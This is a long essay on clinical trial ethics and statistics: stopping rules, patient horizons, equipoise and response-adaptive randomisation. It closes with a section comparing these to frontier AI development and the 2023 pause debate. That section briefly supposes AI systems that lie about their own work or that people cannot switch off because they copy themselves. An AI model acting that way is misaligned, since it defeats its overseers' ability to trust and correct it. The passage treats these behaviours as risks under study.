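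Each further pair therefore makes a serious mistake less likely but leaves fewer patients to benefit from the right choice. Anscombe suggested an approximate rule for when to stop, and Herman Chernoff and John Petkau calculated the exact one numerically in 1981. Their work leads to a simple approximation for the early part of a trial: someone who starts with very vague beliefs should stop once the one-sided p-value falls to about n/N. For such a person, the one-sided p-value is also the probability that the leading treatment is the worse one, so the trial should stop when that probability is no larger than the share of patients who have already taken part.

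With a horizon of 100,000 patients, this means stopping after 100 patients only if the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1%, or after 1,000 only if it is at most 1%.

The rule also applies to the imaginary trial that was halfway through, with 400 patients enrolled and B ahead at a two-sided p-value of 0.19. The one-sided value is about 0.095, and setting 400/N equal to this gives a horizon of about 4,200 patients. This is only a guide, because the approximation is rough by this stage. If fewer than 4,200 patients will ever need the treatment, the committee should stop the trial and give everyone B. If many more will, it should carry on, even though B is probably better. A committee deciding by equipoise would have no reason to consider how common the disease is.

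Jobjörnsson and Christensen think regulators could learn from Anscombe's model. The FDA has traditionally wanted significant results from two trials, which amounts to a combined one-sided threshold of 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, whatever the disease. For a common disease with a horizon of 100 million and a trial of 1,000 people, the model's threshold is much stricter, at a p-value of 0.00001. For a rare disease with a horizon of 100,000 and a trial of 100 people, 0.001 is enough. If a result meets the model's threshold, rejecting the drug would harm public health under the model's assumptions. If the result falls short, the model doesn't settle what a regulator should do, because it implies that the trial should continue when the trial is already over.

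### Why the best trial grows with the square root of the horizon

Many trials have a size fixed in advance. In 2017 Nigel Stallard and colleagues showed that, for a wide range of outcomes, the best fixed size grows with the square root of N, the number of patients with the disease. If 100 times as many patients have the disease, the best trial is about 10 times as large, so a smaller share of patients has to take part.

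A rough argument shows why. The cost of a trial to its participants rises in proportion to n. A trial of n patients can measure the difference between treatments to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so doctors are likely to choose wrongly only if the true difference is about that small. The chance that it is so small is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the harm to each later patient if they do choose wrongly. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss per later patient proportional to 1/n. The total loss is then

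a × n + b × N / n

for some constants a and b, and this is smallest when n = √(bN/a).

The argument assumes that the difference between the treatments could be any size, including almost zero. In the example with success rates of 40% or 60%, the difference can't be that small, so the best trial size grows more slowly.

*Value-based clinical trials* (Alban, Chick and Forster, 2020) obtains the same square-root result when research costs money, but shows that it fails if future benefits are discounted. Britain's health service discounts them by 3.5% a year. At that rate, treating 7,000 new patients a year forever is worth the same as treating about 200,000 today, so the best trial size stops growing.

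### Patients outside the trial, and an unknown horizon

Anscombe assumed that every patient joins the trial while it is running. In practice, most people with the disease stay outside the trial and get the standard treatment until it ends. If the new treatment is better, prolonging the trial harms them too. Jobjörnsson and Christensen find that when there are many such patients, the p-value threshold for adopting the new treatment is about twice as high as in Anscombe's model, so somewhat weaker evidence is enough to justify adopting it.

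Nobody knows N in advance either, since a third treatment may replace both A and B. Jobjörnsson and Christensen treat the arrival of that treatment as random. If it is equally likely to come at any moment, however long doctors have already waited, the expected number of patients still to benefit never shrinks. If the size of the difference is also known, but not its direction, the strength of evidence needed to stop stays the same throughout the trial. With a fixed horizon, weaker evidence is enough as the trial goes on. Jobjörnsson and Christensen also assume that the arrival of a replacement doesn't depend on how good A and B are, which they admit may be wrong. A very good treatment would probably be harder to replace, and so would have a longer horizon.

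The original model values every patient equally, from the first recruit to the last person treated. Critics have often complained that this gives too little weight to ethics. In 1985 Chernoff and Petkau responded by adding *ethical costs* to the model, and in 1987 Petkau worked out the best rule for a trial that must end before it has used up a fixed share of the horizon. If an ethical cost made each success lost by a participant count twice as much as one gained by a later patient, the trial of the probably worse treatment would need 3,200 later patients instead of 1,600. Somebody has to choose this weight, because the model doesn't determine it.

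### Delayed results and money: the stent trial

Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, deal with two further complications. Research and treatment cost money, and results may take months to arrive. They turn the results from each pair of patients into a single sum:

X = λ × (difference in health) − (difference in treatment costs)

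Health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and λ is the amount a health service will pay for one QALY.

Researchers keep enrolling patients while they wait for the first results, and when they stop enrolling, many results are still to come. Chick and colleagues therefore calculate the value of stopping enrollment as the value of deciding once those results are in. Depending on the prior, the best plan may be to run no trial, run a small trial of fixed size, or keep enrolling and check results as they arrive.

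Chick and colleagues applied the method to SIRIUS, a trial that compared drug-releasing stents with bare metal ones in 1,058 patients. Stents are small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries around the heart. Recruitment took about seven months and the main results came after a year, so the researchers had finished enrolling patients before any of those results existed. Chick and colleagues assumed that two million later patients would benefit, that each pair of patients cost $200 to enrol and that a QALY was worth $50,000. They gave the prior the weight of 20 pairs.

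For someone who began by expecting no difference between the stents, the researchers' design was worth about $20 million more than a trial of the actual size, or $10 for each of two million patients. It was worth about $10 million more than the best trial of fixed size. With a year's delay, the researchers would enrol 907 pairs before seeing any results, compared with 529 pairs in the real trial, so the gain did not come from using fewer participants. The extra information was worth its cost because each pair cost so little and there were so many later patients.

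The model can include or exclude participants' own results. Chick and colleagues excluded them, as they note traditional designs implicitly do. This probably made little difference to the answer, since there were at most 4,000 participants and two million later patients. But it means that the calculation counted research spending and delay as downsides, and did not include harm to the people in the trial.

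### The shoulder fracture trial

Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, asked when the same method would have stopped the ProFHER trial, whose research costs they knew in detail. Between 2008 and 2011, the trial randomised 250 British patients with an upper arm broken near the shoulder to surgery or a sling. Surgery worked no better than the sling and cost £1,758 more per patient.

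The reanalysis began with a prior centred on no difference, which carried only as much weight as data from two pairs of patients. Research costs were about £4,080 per pair. Results took a year, by which time the researchers would have enrolled 47 pairs. From then on, the reanalysis included a check of the results after every ten pairs.

Recruitment would have stopped after 107 pairs instead of 125. At that point, results from 60 pairs were in, and surgery looked worse than a sling by £1,110 per patient. The remaining results would have widened the gap to about £1,810. Stopping early would have saved about £73,000, or 5% of the budget, without changing the recommendation.

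The result of one trial could be due to luck, so Forster and colleagues also simulated 5,000 versions of the trial by drawing at random from its real results, allowing up to 250 pairs in each. On average, these versions stopped after 77 pairs, 38% fewer than in the real trial, and saved 13% of the budget. The sling was the recommended treatment in 92% of them. Running every version to 250 pairs raised that to 99.3% but cost about £706,000 more.

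A second simulation suggests that the method understated the uncertainty. Forster and colleagues drew the results from the normal curve that their model assumes. The trials stopped after 88 pairs on average, and every one of them favoured the sling. The final estimates varied only about a third as much as those drawn from the real data. If real results vary more than the model allows for, a rule built on the model will tend to stop trials too soon. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) offers a way to avoid this problem, because its method does not require the costs and benefits to follow any particular curve.

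The savings are also small compared with what is at stake. Alban and colleagues estimate that there are 7,000 such fractures a year. Operating on all these patients instead of giving them slings would cost about £12 million a year, so a difference of even a few percentage points in the chance of a wrong recommendation could outweigh £200,000 of research money. But a shorter trial gives an answer sooner, and many patients were having surgery that did them no good while the trial ran.

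### What the answer depends on

The horizon is often little more than a guess. Forster and colleagues point out that it depends on how many people have the condition and how long doctors will keep using the result. For ProFHER, Alban and colleagues assumed 15 years, or 105,000 patients, while an earlier analysis had assumed six years. By the square-root rule, that change alone makes the best trial almost 60% larger.

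The best trial size also depends on whether a longer trial reduces the number of patients who can benefit from its result. If that number is fixed whenever the trial ends, and future benefits count in full, the formula of Alban and colleagues gives a best size of about 180 pairs. If the result is useful only until a fixed date, each month of recruitment reduces the number who benefit. Under that assumption, and if future benefits are discounted and new hospitals become harder to recruit, they calculate a best size of 25 pairs, enrolled faster than in the real trial. Both figures are based on data from the same trial, which had 125 pairs.

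The prior's centre and width both affect the answer. The centre determines which treatment looks better, and so how much participants can expect to lose. In the earlier example, lowering the probability that the new treatment is better from 10% to 5% more than doubled the number of later patients needed. The width reflects how much there is to learn. Someone who is almost certain which treatment is better will see little value in any trial, and the calculation will not show whether that certainty is misplaced. A committee could repeat the calculation with a sceptic's prior and an enthusiast's, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues do for the posterior. If both results favour continuing, the choice of prior matters less.

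The calculation also assumes that doctors will act on the result. Spiegelhalter and colleagues doubted this, and the ProFHER reanalysis supports their doubt. About 37% of the resampled trials stopped at the first check, with 57 pairs. In a survey, about half the surgeons who replied said they had changed their practice because of the real trial. Forster and colleagues doubt that a trial less than half the size would have been credible enough to do the same.

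Trials that are large enough to identify the better treatment may still be too small to produce a statistically significant result. For the smallest difference that the ProFHER planners thought important, Alban and colleagues found that their best trial with a fixed end date would pick the right treatment at least 87% of the time but have at most a 22% chance of a significant result. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* reports a wider gap in a simulation where the new treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 55%. The design with the highest expected utility needed only 14 patients per group on average, but only 18% of its trials reached a 97.5% probability that the new treatment was better. A conventional trial with 100 patients per group detected the difference 95% of the time.

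If the person running the trial also chooses everyone's treatment, the smaller trial may well be the right one. Other doctors usually choose, though, and many will wait for a significant result. A committee can allow for this by counting only the patients whose doctors would change their minds. If the trial of the probably worse treatment would persuade only half of doctors to switch, it would need 3,200 later patients to be worthwhile. If a larger trial would persuade more doctors, the extra participants add value even when their results are unlikely to change the committee's own view.

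## May participants be asked to bear expected harm for later patients?

Under the value-of-information rule, a trial can be worth running even if people would do better not to join it. In the earlier example, experts were 90% sure that a new treatment would succeed in only 40% of patients, compared with 50% for the standard one. Receiving the new treatment therefore lowered a participant's expected chance of success by 8 percentage points, but under the rule the trial was worth running once about 1,600 later patients stood to benefit.

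In 1971 the French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz named the two sides of this conflict *collective ethics* and *individual ethics*. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, quotes their definitions: researchers following collective ethics maximise the total benefit to the whole group of patients, while those following individual ethics maximise the benefit to each patient at the moment that patient needs treatment.

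Doctors who followed individual ethics strictly would never find out whether the new treatment works. They would give the first patient the standard treatment, because a 50% chance of success is better than 42%. They would learn nothing about the new treatment from the result, so they would treat the next patient the same way. If the experts were wrong, every later patient would have a chance of success 10 percentage points lower than necessary. Collective ethics has the opposite fault, since it sets no limit on what 200 people may lose if enough others gain.

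Some writers use "individual ethics" more loosely, to mean concern for the people in a trial rather than for future patients. Sim points out that this only compares a small group with a larger one. A trial that helps most of its participants by giving a few of them worse treatment could satisfy the loose sense but not the strict one.

### Does disagreement among experts protect the patient?

Freedman hoped clinical equipoise would remove the conflict, because patients who joined a trial would give up nothing the profession could confidently have offered them. The law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2002 that this reasoning confuses what doctors should believe with what they should do.

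Suppose a doctor believes that a feverish patient doesn't have a particular infection, but thinks there is a 10% chance that he does. The infection kills half of the people who go untreated, so withholding an antibiotic would mean a 5% risk of death. She should prescribe one if it is safe and cheap. Hellman used a similar case to show that the right treatment depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the doctor's beliefs. Even when experts are unsure which of two treatments works better in general, one may therefore be clearly better for a particular patient.

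The philosopher Fred Gifford has a different objection. A doctor treating one patient has to choose now, so evidence that slightly favors one treatment is enough, but a regulator or a profession deciding how to treat everyone needs much firmer evidence. Freedman expected clinical equipoise to end at about the point where a trial settled the dispute, but Gifford thinks it usually ends well before then.

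Gifford imagines a field whose experts agree about all the earlier studies and side effects, and are all exactly undecided. One good result would tip them all towards the new treatment and end clinical equipoise, but nobody would want a regulator to approve a drug on one result. Real experts disagree more, so their uncertainty lasts longer. Even so, the last doubter may become willing to choose the new treatment for his next patient long before he thinks the trial should end. If researchers keep recruiting after that and tell patients that the experts are undecided, Gifford says, they are telling them something false. Colin Begg was in this doubter's position, because he wanted more evidence on ECMO but would have chosen it for his own child.

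Emily Evans and Alex John London replied to Hellman that experts can be uncertain about an individual patient as well as about patients in general. On their reading of clinical equipoise, a patient may enter a trial only if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each treatment for that patient. If a patient has another illness that treatment A would worsen, and every expert would therefore give him B, he should stay out of the trial even if it is acceptable for other people.

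Evans and London also describe a patient whose doctor recommends A, while a second, equally qualified doctor recommends B. He then learns that the profession is split in the same way. Neither doctor is uncertain, but they think the patient may reasonably let a trial assign his treatment. They argue that forbidding this would be paternalistic because it would give one doctor's opinion authority over his options.

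This is a good answer to Hellman, but it does little to solve Gifford's problem. The trial may continue while a reasonable minority still prefers the treatment that is doing worse. Once that minority changes its mind, the trial has to stop, even if the evidence is still too weak to guide the treatment of thousands of people.

The reply also gives patients a weaker guarantee than Lellouch and Schwartz's individual ethics does. Each patient gets a treatment that some competent doctors would choose, but it may not be the one with the best expected result. If nine in ten experts recommend A for a patient, and he has no special reason to trust the tenth, he should probably want A.

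### What may research ask of people?

Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that trials should not be held to the rules of medical care, because a doctor's purpose is to help her patient, while a researcher's is to produce knowledge for future patients. Patients often miss this difference and assume that their treatment in a trial is chosen to suit them, a mistake known as the *therapeutic misconception*. Miller and Brody thought that defenders of equipoise made a version of the same mistake.

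In their view, a researcher's main duty to participants is not to exploit them. The study must be valuable and scientifically sound, its risks must be reasonable, and the researchers must select participants fairly. Independent reviewers must approve it, and people must join freely, knowing what is involved.

London objected that hardly anything in Miller and Brody's position limits how much a participant can lose. Under the usual definition, a risk is reasonable if the knowledge gained is valuable enough to outweigh it. With enough later patients, almost any loss to a volunteer could then be reasonable, and their position would be close to the value-of-information rule plus consent.

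Miller later defended a version with an upper limit on risk. In the *BMJ* debate *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (2017), Hey, London and colleagues argued for equipoise, while Annette Rid and Miller argued against it. Rid and Miller favour a *net risks* framework. A net risk comes from something researchers do purely for the study, with no compensating benefit to the participant. Rid and Miller would allow such a risk if the study has social value, the researchers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable, and the value of the research justifies the remaining risk. They would also set an absolute upper limit that no amount of social value can override.

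Rid and Miller point out that defenders of equipoise already accept some net risks. A trial of drug-releasing stents may require patients to have an extra catheter threaded into the heart so that researchers can measure whether the artery has narrowed again. The patients don't need this procedure. But the same defenders would reject a placebo group in a trial of a new angina drug, even if the study needed one, because those patients would miss out on effective care. Rid and Miller ask why the source of the harm should matter if the risk is acceptable in both cases.

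The strongest point in the debate seems to be that, for a patient, a one in a thousand chance of serious harm is equally bad whether it comes from a catheter or from going without a pill. Hey and colleagues reply that equipoise lets people join a trial without worrying that researchers will sacrifice their interests to science, and that the alternatives require more altruism from patients. That may be a good reason to keep equipoise as a public promise, particularly if people would otherwise avoid trials, but neither side offers evidence on how patients would react.

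The two sides disagree less about trials that would teach nobody anything. Hey and colleagues cite a review of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of its effect had settled after 12 trials, and the other 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little scientific gain. A value-of-information rule would probably have prevented most of those later trials, since another result was unlikely to change what surgeons did. Rid and Miller's requirement that research have social value leads to the same conclusion.

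### Limits on the calculation

A committee could use any of these positions to restrict a value-of-information rule. The committee would still look for the trial with the largest expected gain, but only among trials that treat participants acceptably.

#### No expected loss

The strictest restriction is that no participant may expect to do worse by joining. Edwards and colleagues defend it by arguing that it should satisfy both people who care only about total benefit and followers of Kant, who object to using people merely as a means.

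Whether a patient can expect to lose by joining a trial depends on what treatment they could get elsewhere. Under Lilford's rule, treatments available outside the trial must have equal expected utility for the patient, while a treatment available only in the trial must be expected to do at least as well as the standard treatment.

The trial of the probably worse treatment fails this test, because 42% is less than 50%. The trial would fail even if the new treatment cured everyone in the one case in ten where the experts are wrong, since the treatment's expected success rate would be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%.

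But a trial can pass even when experts are 90% sure that the new treatment is worse. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it succeeds in 48% of patients and a 10% chance that it succeeds in 70%. Its expected success rate is 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 70% = 50.2%, slightly better than the standard. Someone who can get the new treatment only by joining the trial therefore has a small reason to join. The expected loss depends on how much better or worse the treatment might be, as well as on how likely it is to be worse.

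#### A reasonable minority

Hey and colleagues would instead require each treatment in a trial to be consistent with competent medical care, so participants could receive a treatment only if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it.

Whether this rule permits the trial depends on how the 90% arises. If every expert is 90% sure that the new treatment is worse, none of them would recommend it, and the trial may not begin. If nine experts in ten are certain it is worse and the tenth is certain it is better, the trial may be acceptable, provided one in ten counts as a reasonable minority. The average belief is the same in both cases, as is the expected loss for a patient who trusts all the experts equally.

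London and his co-authors can answer that, if the new treatment is on the market, a patient in the second case could already get it by finding the right doctor. The trial then exposes him only to what ordinary medical practice allows. This is a reasonable standard for what doctors may offer, but it doesn't limit the expected loss.

#### A cap on the loss

Rid and Miller's upper limit does, although they don't suggest a figure. Suppose the limit is a loss as bad as a one in a thousand chance of death, which is 0.1 on a scale where death counts as 100. Let p be the probability that the new treatment is better. In the example, someone given the new treatment loses an expected 0.1 − 0.2p of a success, so the trial is acceptable if

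(0.1 − 0.2p) × (harm from a failed treatment) ≤ 0.1

| Harm from a failed treatment (death = 100) | Lowest acceptable probability that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 1 | Any |

Unlike the 80 to 20 limit on expert opinion, the cap takes account of what patients stand to lose. It would allow the trial that experts are 90% sure about for a minor complaint but not for a deadly disease. The formula doesn't include the number of later patients, so a disease being common cannot justify a larger sacrifice by participants.

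The cap has to apply to the people who get the worse treatment. If it applied to the average participant, researchers could meet it by giving the new treatment to only one person in a hundred, who would still lose just as much. London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, rules this out with a principle he calls "no impermissible gambles", under which it is wrong to enter someone in a lottery for a treatment that it would be wrong to give her outright.

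A serious weakness of a low cap, however, is that a single bad result can end the trial. Suppose the experts begin at 50% and a failed treatment counts as 10. If the first person given the new treatment does badly, the probability that it is better falls to 40%. The table requires at least 45%, so the trial would have to stop. Fried's rule had the same weakness, and a ban on any expected loss is even more fragile.

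The committee could apply the cap only when the trial starts, but people who joined later would then have less protection than those who joined first. The cap would have to allow a drop of 9 percentage points in the success rate for the trial to continue until experts were 95% sure the new treatment was worse. For a fatal disease, that would raise the risk of death by 9 percentage points, which hardly anyone would call an acceptable research risk.

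#### Consent to a disclosed loss

The bioethicist Robert Veatch thinks only the participant's own view of the options matters morally. A person who knows she can expect to do worse in a trial may still want to join to help others. In a trial of the probably worse treatment, the consent form would have to state that her chance of success is 50% outside the trial and an expected 46% inside it, if half the participants are assigned to each treatment.

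If she understands this and still wants to join, the researchers do not seem to wrong her. Surgeons already remove a kidney from healthy people who want to give it to a stranger, even though the donor runs a small risk of death and gets no medical benefit.

But Kadane found in his interviews that many people who sign consent forms don't understand them this well. Gifford doubts that consent alone can justify the expected loss while the therapeutic misconception is so common. Researchers might also argue that the closer attention participants receive makes up for the loss. Edwards and colleagues think this benefit may be real, but say nobody should use it to persuade people to join.

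Consent therefore works better with a cap on expected harm, because the cap also protects people who sign without understanding. Consent and a cap together would allow some trials that equipoise forbids, mainly of treatments for less serious conditions. This approach doesn't work for people who cannot consent to the risk, such as newborn babies or members of the public exposed to the risks of an AI system that someone else is building. The case for allowing no expected loss is much stronger for them.

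### Can changing the odds remove the conflict?

Some statisticians hope to reduce participants' sacrifice with response-adaptive randomisation, which raises the chance of being assigned to the treatment that is doing better, as in the Michigan ECMO trial. The mathematics comes from the *bandit problem*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds he doesn't know. With each pull, he may win money and he learns more about that machine's odds.

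*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) calls these two aims earning and learning, and explains that they conflict because researchers must give every treatment to some patients to find out which is best, so they cannot give all patients the best one. This bandit problem seems well suited to clinical trials, but by 2015 nobody had used its solution in a real one. Peter Armitage had remarked that either the theorists were solving the wrong problem or the people running trials were to blame for not knowing about the theorists' work.

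One obstacle was the amount of computing needed when a trial's results would affect a very large number of patients. *Bandit solutions provide unified ethical models for randomized clinical trials* (2009), by William Press, offers rules of thumb that come close to the best solution even then. One of them works when the number of patients is unknown or unlimited, so nobody has to guess the patient horizon. The quantity that the method minimises can also include different ideas of a doctor's duty. Adaptive assignment exposes substantially fewer patients to avoidable treatment failures than a trial with fixed, equal groups does.

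Despite this advantage, bandit designs make some patients worse off for the sake of others. When the information is valuable enough, a design that maximises the total benefit across all patients will give an early patient the treatment that currently looks worse, which a doctor following individual ethics would never do.

Richard Royall, a critic of the Harvard ECMO trial, argued that if the evidence for treatment A is strong enough to lower a patient's chance of getting B, a doctor devoted to that patient must give her A "not just with high probability, but with certainty". Sim agrees. Advocates defend adaptive randomisation by saying that most participants get the better treatment. They often present this as concern for individuals, but it is an argument from collective ethics, and it doesn't justify the method to the participants who get the worse treatment.

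#### Proportions and numbers

Assigning a smaller share of patients to the worse treatment doesn't always mean fewer patients receive it, because uneven groups give less precise comparisons and so the trial has to be larger. Suppose a trial with 200 people in each group is precise enough, and results vary equally in both groups. If the researchers instead gave 80% of participants the better treatment from the start, they would need 625 people for the same precision, with 125 on the worse treatment.

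In that case 75 fewer people would get the worse treatment, but the trial would be more than 50% larger. Because the researchers don't know at the start which treatment is better, an adaptive trial begins with roughly equal groups, and early results may by chance shift assignment toward the worse treatment. The reduction is therefore smaller than in this calculation, and Sim notes that more people may end up on the worse treatment than in an ordinary trial. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* also notes that researchers may have to enlarge a trial if they want to help its participants without weakening the evidence for future patients.

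The gains are also uneven. People who join early get little or no benefit because there are few results to act on. Most who join late get the favoured treatment, but a few still get one that the evidence by then strongly disfavours. If patients knew this, those who could wait would want to join late, but the sickest often cannot wait. Shifting the odds of assignment may also strengthen the therapeutic misconception, since a participant could easily think the odds reflect a judgment about her own case.

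#### A model of the medical profession

London offers a different justification, and would treat the odds of assignment to each treatment in an adaptive trial as representing an ideal medical profession. In that profession, groups of well-informed experts favour different treatments, and the groups grow or shrink as evidence comes in. The odds represent a patient's chance of meeting a doctor from each group. Critics assume instead that the odds express the beliefs of one person, who ought to act on them.

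In the divided version of the 90% case, suppose that nine experts in ten give the standard treatment, with its 50% success rate, and the tenth gives the new one, which has an expected success rate of 42% for someone who trusts all ten equally. A patient who sees one of them at random has a 49.2% chance of success. Her chance would be 46% in a trial with equal groups, and again 49.2% in a trial with nine-to-one odds of receiving the standard treatment. London's model would therefore let her join a trial with those odds without expecting to do worse than in ordinary practice, though she would do slightly better by asking for the standard treatment.

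However, real adaptive trials calculate the odds of receiving each treatment from patients' results rather than from doctors' opinions. After a run of bad results, a trial might still assign one patient in ten to the new treatment when no informed expert would recommend it. London's principles would then forbid including that treatment at all. To rely on his defence, a trial would need to check what informed experts still think, for example by showing the results to an independent panel. Sim criticises people who justify the changing odds by the welfare of participants, but does not challenge London's account.

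Whether adaptive randomisation is worthwhile also depends on the trial. London reports a consensus that it is less efficient than using groups of equal size when a trial has only two treatments. It looks much better when a trial compares several treatments with a shared control group and results arrive quickly.

### The 2026 exchange

Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) returned to these arguments in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, published in the journal *Clinical Trials* in August 2026. They drew on a workshop in Cambridge of 113 statisticians, ethicists, regulators, patients and others. They call a trial adaptive if its protocol specifies in advance how the emerging results will change some part of it. This includes planned early stopping, dropping a treatment and changing the number of participants, as well as changing the odds of being assigned each treatment.

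Their main argument is that a fixed design can be unethical when its planners guess wrong. Suppose a trial is designed to have a 90% chance of detecting an important difference. If the variance in patients' results is 50% higher than the planners assumed, that chance drops to about 75%, and participants bear the same burdens for a trial that is more likely to miss the difference. The researchers could instead plan to check the variability partway through and enlarge the trial if necessary. They can do this without learning which treatment is ahead, so it need not disturb anyone's equipoise.

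Baas and colleagues want researchers to explain a decision to adapt a trial, or not to, in terms of three values: useful knowledge, avoidable harm to participants and careful use of scarce resources. These are also the main quantities in the value-of-information rule, which has to put them on a common scale. Baas and colleagues instead leave the balance between them to judgment in each case. They accept that adaptive trials have drawbacks, including greater complexity and a greater risk that interim results will leak.

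Baas, Pin and colleagues' *Rejoinder* (2026) answers three statisticians' replies in the journal. Janet Wittes and Stephen Senn each preferred a different definition of "adaptive". Wittes also worried about the burden on data monitoring committees, and Senn noted that many supposedly modern methods are old ones that never caught on. Colin Begg, who had discussed the Harvard ECMO trial 37 years earlier, thought planned interim analyses were now so common that "fixed" trials were a straw man. In reply, Baas and colleagues cited a 2016 review that found such designs in only 74 of 54,752 registered trials.

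The sharpest disagreement was about response-adaptive randomisation, which Begg called "explicitly unethical". Baas and colleagues think he takes equipoise to mean an even split of opinion. They argue that if 40% of experts favour a treatment, those experts may ethically always give it to their own patients, so a trial may give it to some of its participants.

This refutes the idea that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. It is less convincing as a defence of changing the odds during a trial for the participants' benefit, because it doesn't answer Royall. When the trial begins to favour A, 40% of experts may still support treatment B. If so, both treatments remain acceptable, and the participants' welfare gives researchers no clear reason to change the odds. If the results are strong enough that participants need protection from B, it is unclear why some of them should still get it. London's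 picture of shrinking and growing groups of experts is meant to fill this gap, but it works only if the odds follow informed opinion.

Begg also doubted that research ethicists can judge technical features of trial design. Baas and colleagues say that ethicists and statisticians should therefore work together more closely. Begg's doubt seems well founded for now, since some ethics board chairs whom Dewar and colleagues interviewed would take the investigator's word that equipoise existed.

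## Who defends frontier AI development as a way to learn about alignment?

The conflict between what participants lose and what later patients gain has a parallel in *frontier development*, the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies that do this impose some risk on everyone else. One reason they and their defenders give for doing it is that the companies learn how to make such systems safe.

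*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its answers score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every new situation. A badly aligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but people might be unable to switch off a badly aligned system that could outwit them and copy itself to other computers. *Alignment difficulty* refers to how hard this is to prevent, which nobody knows. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and with roughly the approach they were using at the time.

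Someone who fears this danger might still want stronger models, because weak ones may reveal little about it. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a company tests whether a model lies about its own work. A model too weak to keep up a lie will pass either way, so the result doesn't change the odds. A stronger model might pass 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 50% of the time if it is hard. A pass would then raise the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 64%, and a failure would lower it to 17%. But if alignment is hard, the stronger model could also do serious damage.

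### Four premises

The argument for building the stronger model anyway runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how hard alignment is.
2. Training and studying more capable models will reduce this uncertainty more than further work on existing models would.
3. Developers and governments will act on what they learn, for instance by stopping if alignment turns out to be very hard.
4. The expected benefit of these better decisions outweighs the expected harm from building the models.

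The conclusion of this argument is that developers should build the next model. Defenders rarely state all four premises, and some doubt one or another, but the conclusion depends on all of them. As under the value-of-information rule for trials, the results must be able to change a decision, and the gain must outweigh the harm. The second premise is easy to overstate because researchers would keep learning during a pause, so the value of the next model is only what they would learn from it beyond that.

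### The dispute in 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Later that year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave one of the fullest defences of the second premise. She argued that people almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. In her view, a pause would break this process because researchers would have no model stronger than GPT-4 on which to test their ideas.

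Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people working on alignment had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and Belrose thought the results ranged from unhelpful to misleading. The record is a little better than that, because those years also produced an early version of one success she cited, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the early version in 2017, after trying it on simulated robots and video games. But nobody could see how well it worked on capable language models until such models existed, so the example partly supports her.

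Belrose also worried that when a pause ended, laboratories could jump to far stronger models at once instead of learning from each small step. The computing power that a given sum could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, laboratories could buy 16 times as much for the same money when it ended.

Her argument gives the first premise only limited support, though. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, and she was optimistic about later systems because researchers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. She wanted stronger models mainly so that researchers could keep correcting them, and much less to find out whether alignment was possible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in an interview that the only way he knew to solve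 the problem was to iterate, learn early and limit how often people must get something right the first time.

Karnofsky looked at the same models and reached the opposite conclusion: he would have had the whole world pause. He agreed that stronger models would be informative, but wrote that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" from existing ones, and that nobody could rule out that a modest step up would produce a model capable of catastrophe. His pause would have covered new chips and algorithms as well as training. It would have lasted until developers could see how to go some way further with negligible catastrophic risk, and they would have paused again after doing so. He thought decades of small steps and pauses might be right. This is close to a trial with frequent interim analyses and a strict cap on risk.

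He was less sure about a pause that left out some countries or some ways of improving AI. He thought an American ban on larger training runs, with broad public support, would probably be good. One that rested on executive orders which the next president might cancel would be bad. In the meantime he backed *responsible scaling policies*, under which a company commits itself in advance to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. People who think scaling helps alignment research could support these too. (Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

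Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt frontier development. Belrose's evidence included the lack of success before 2020 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work. They see that failure as a sign of how hard the problem is. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to overpower people, and that what they learn must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Soares has compared this to launching a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. On this view, researchers get the most important result when nobody can act on it, so the second and third premises both fail.

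Belrose and these two disagree mainly about how much changes as systems get stronger. She expected each system to be only modestly stronger than the last, so that well-tested models could help researchers align the next. They think a decisive change will come at some point, however small the steps are. More experience with models on the safe side of that point cannot fully settle who is right.

### What the laboratories say now

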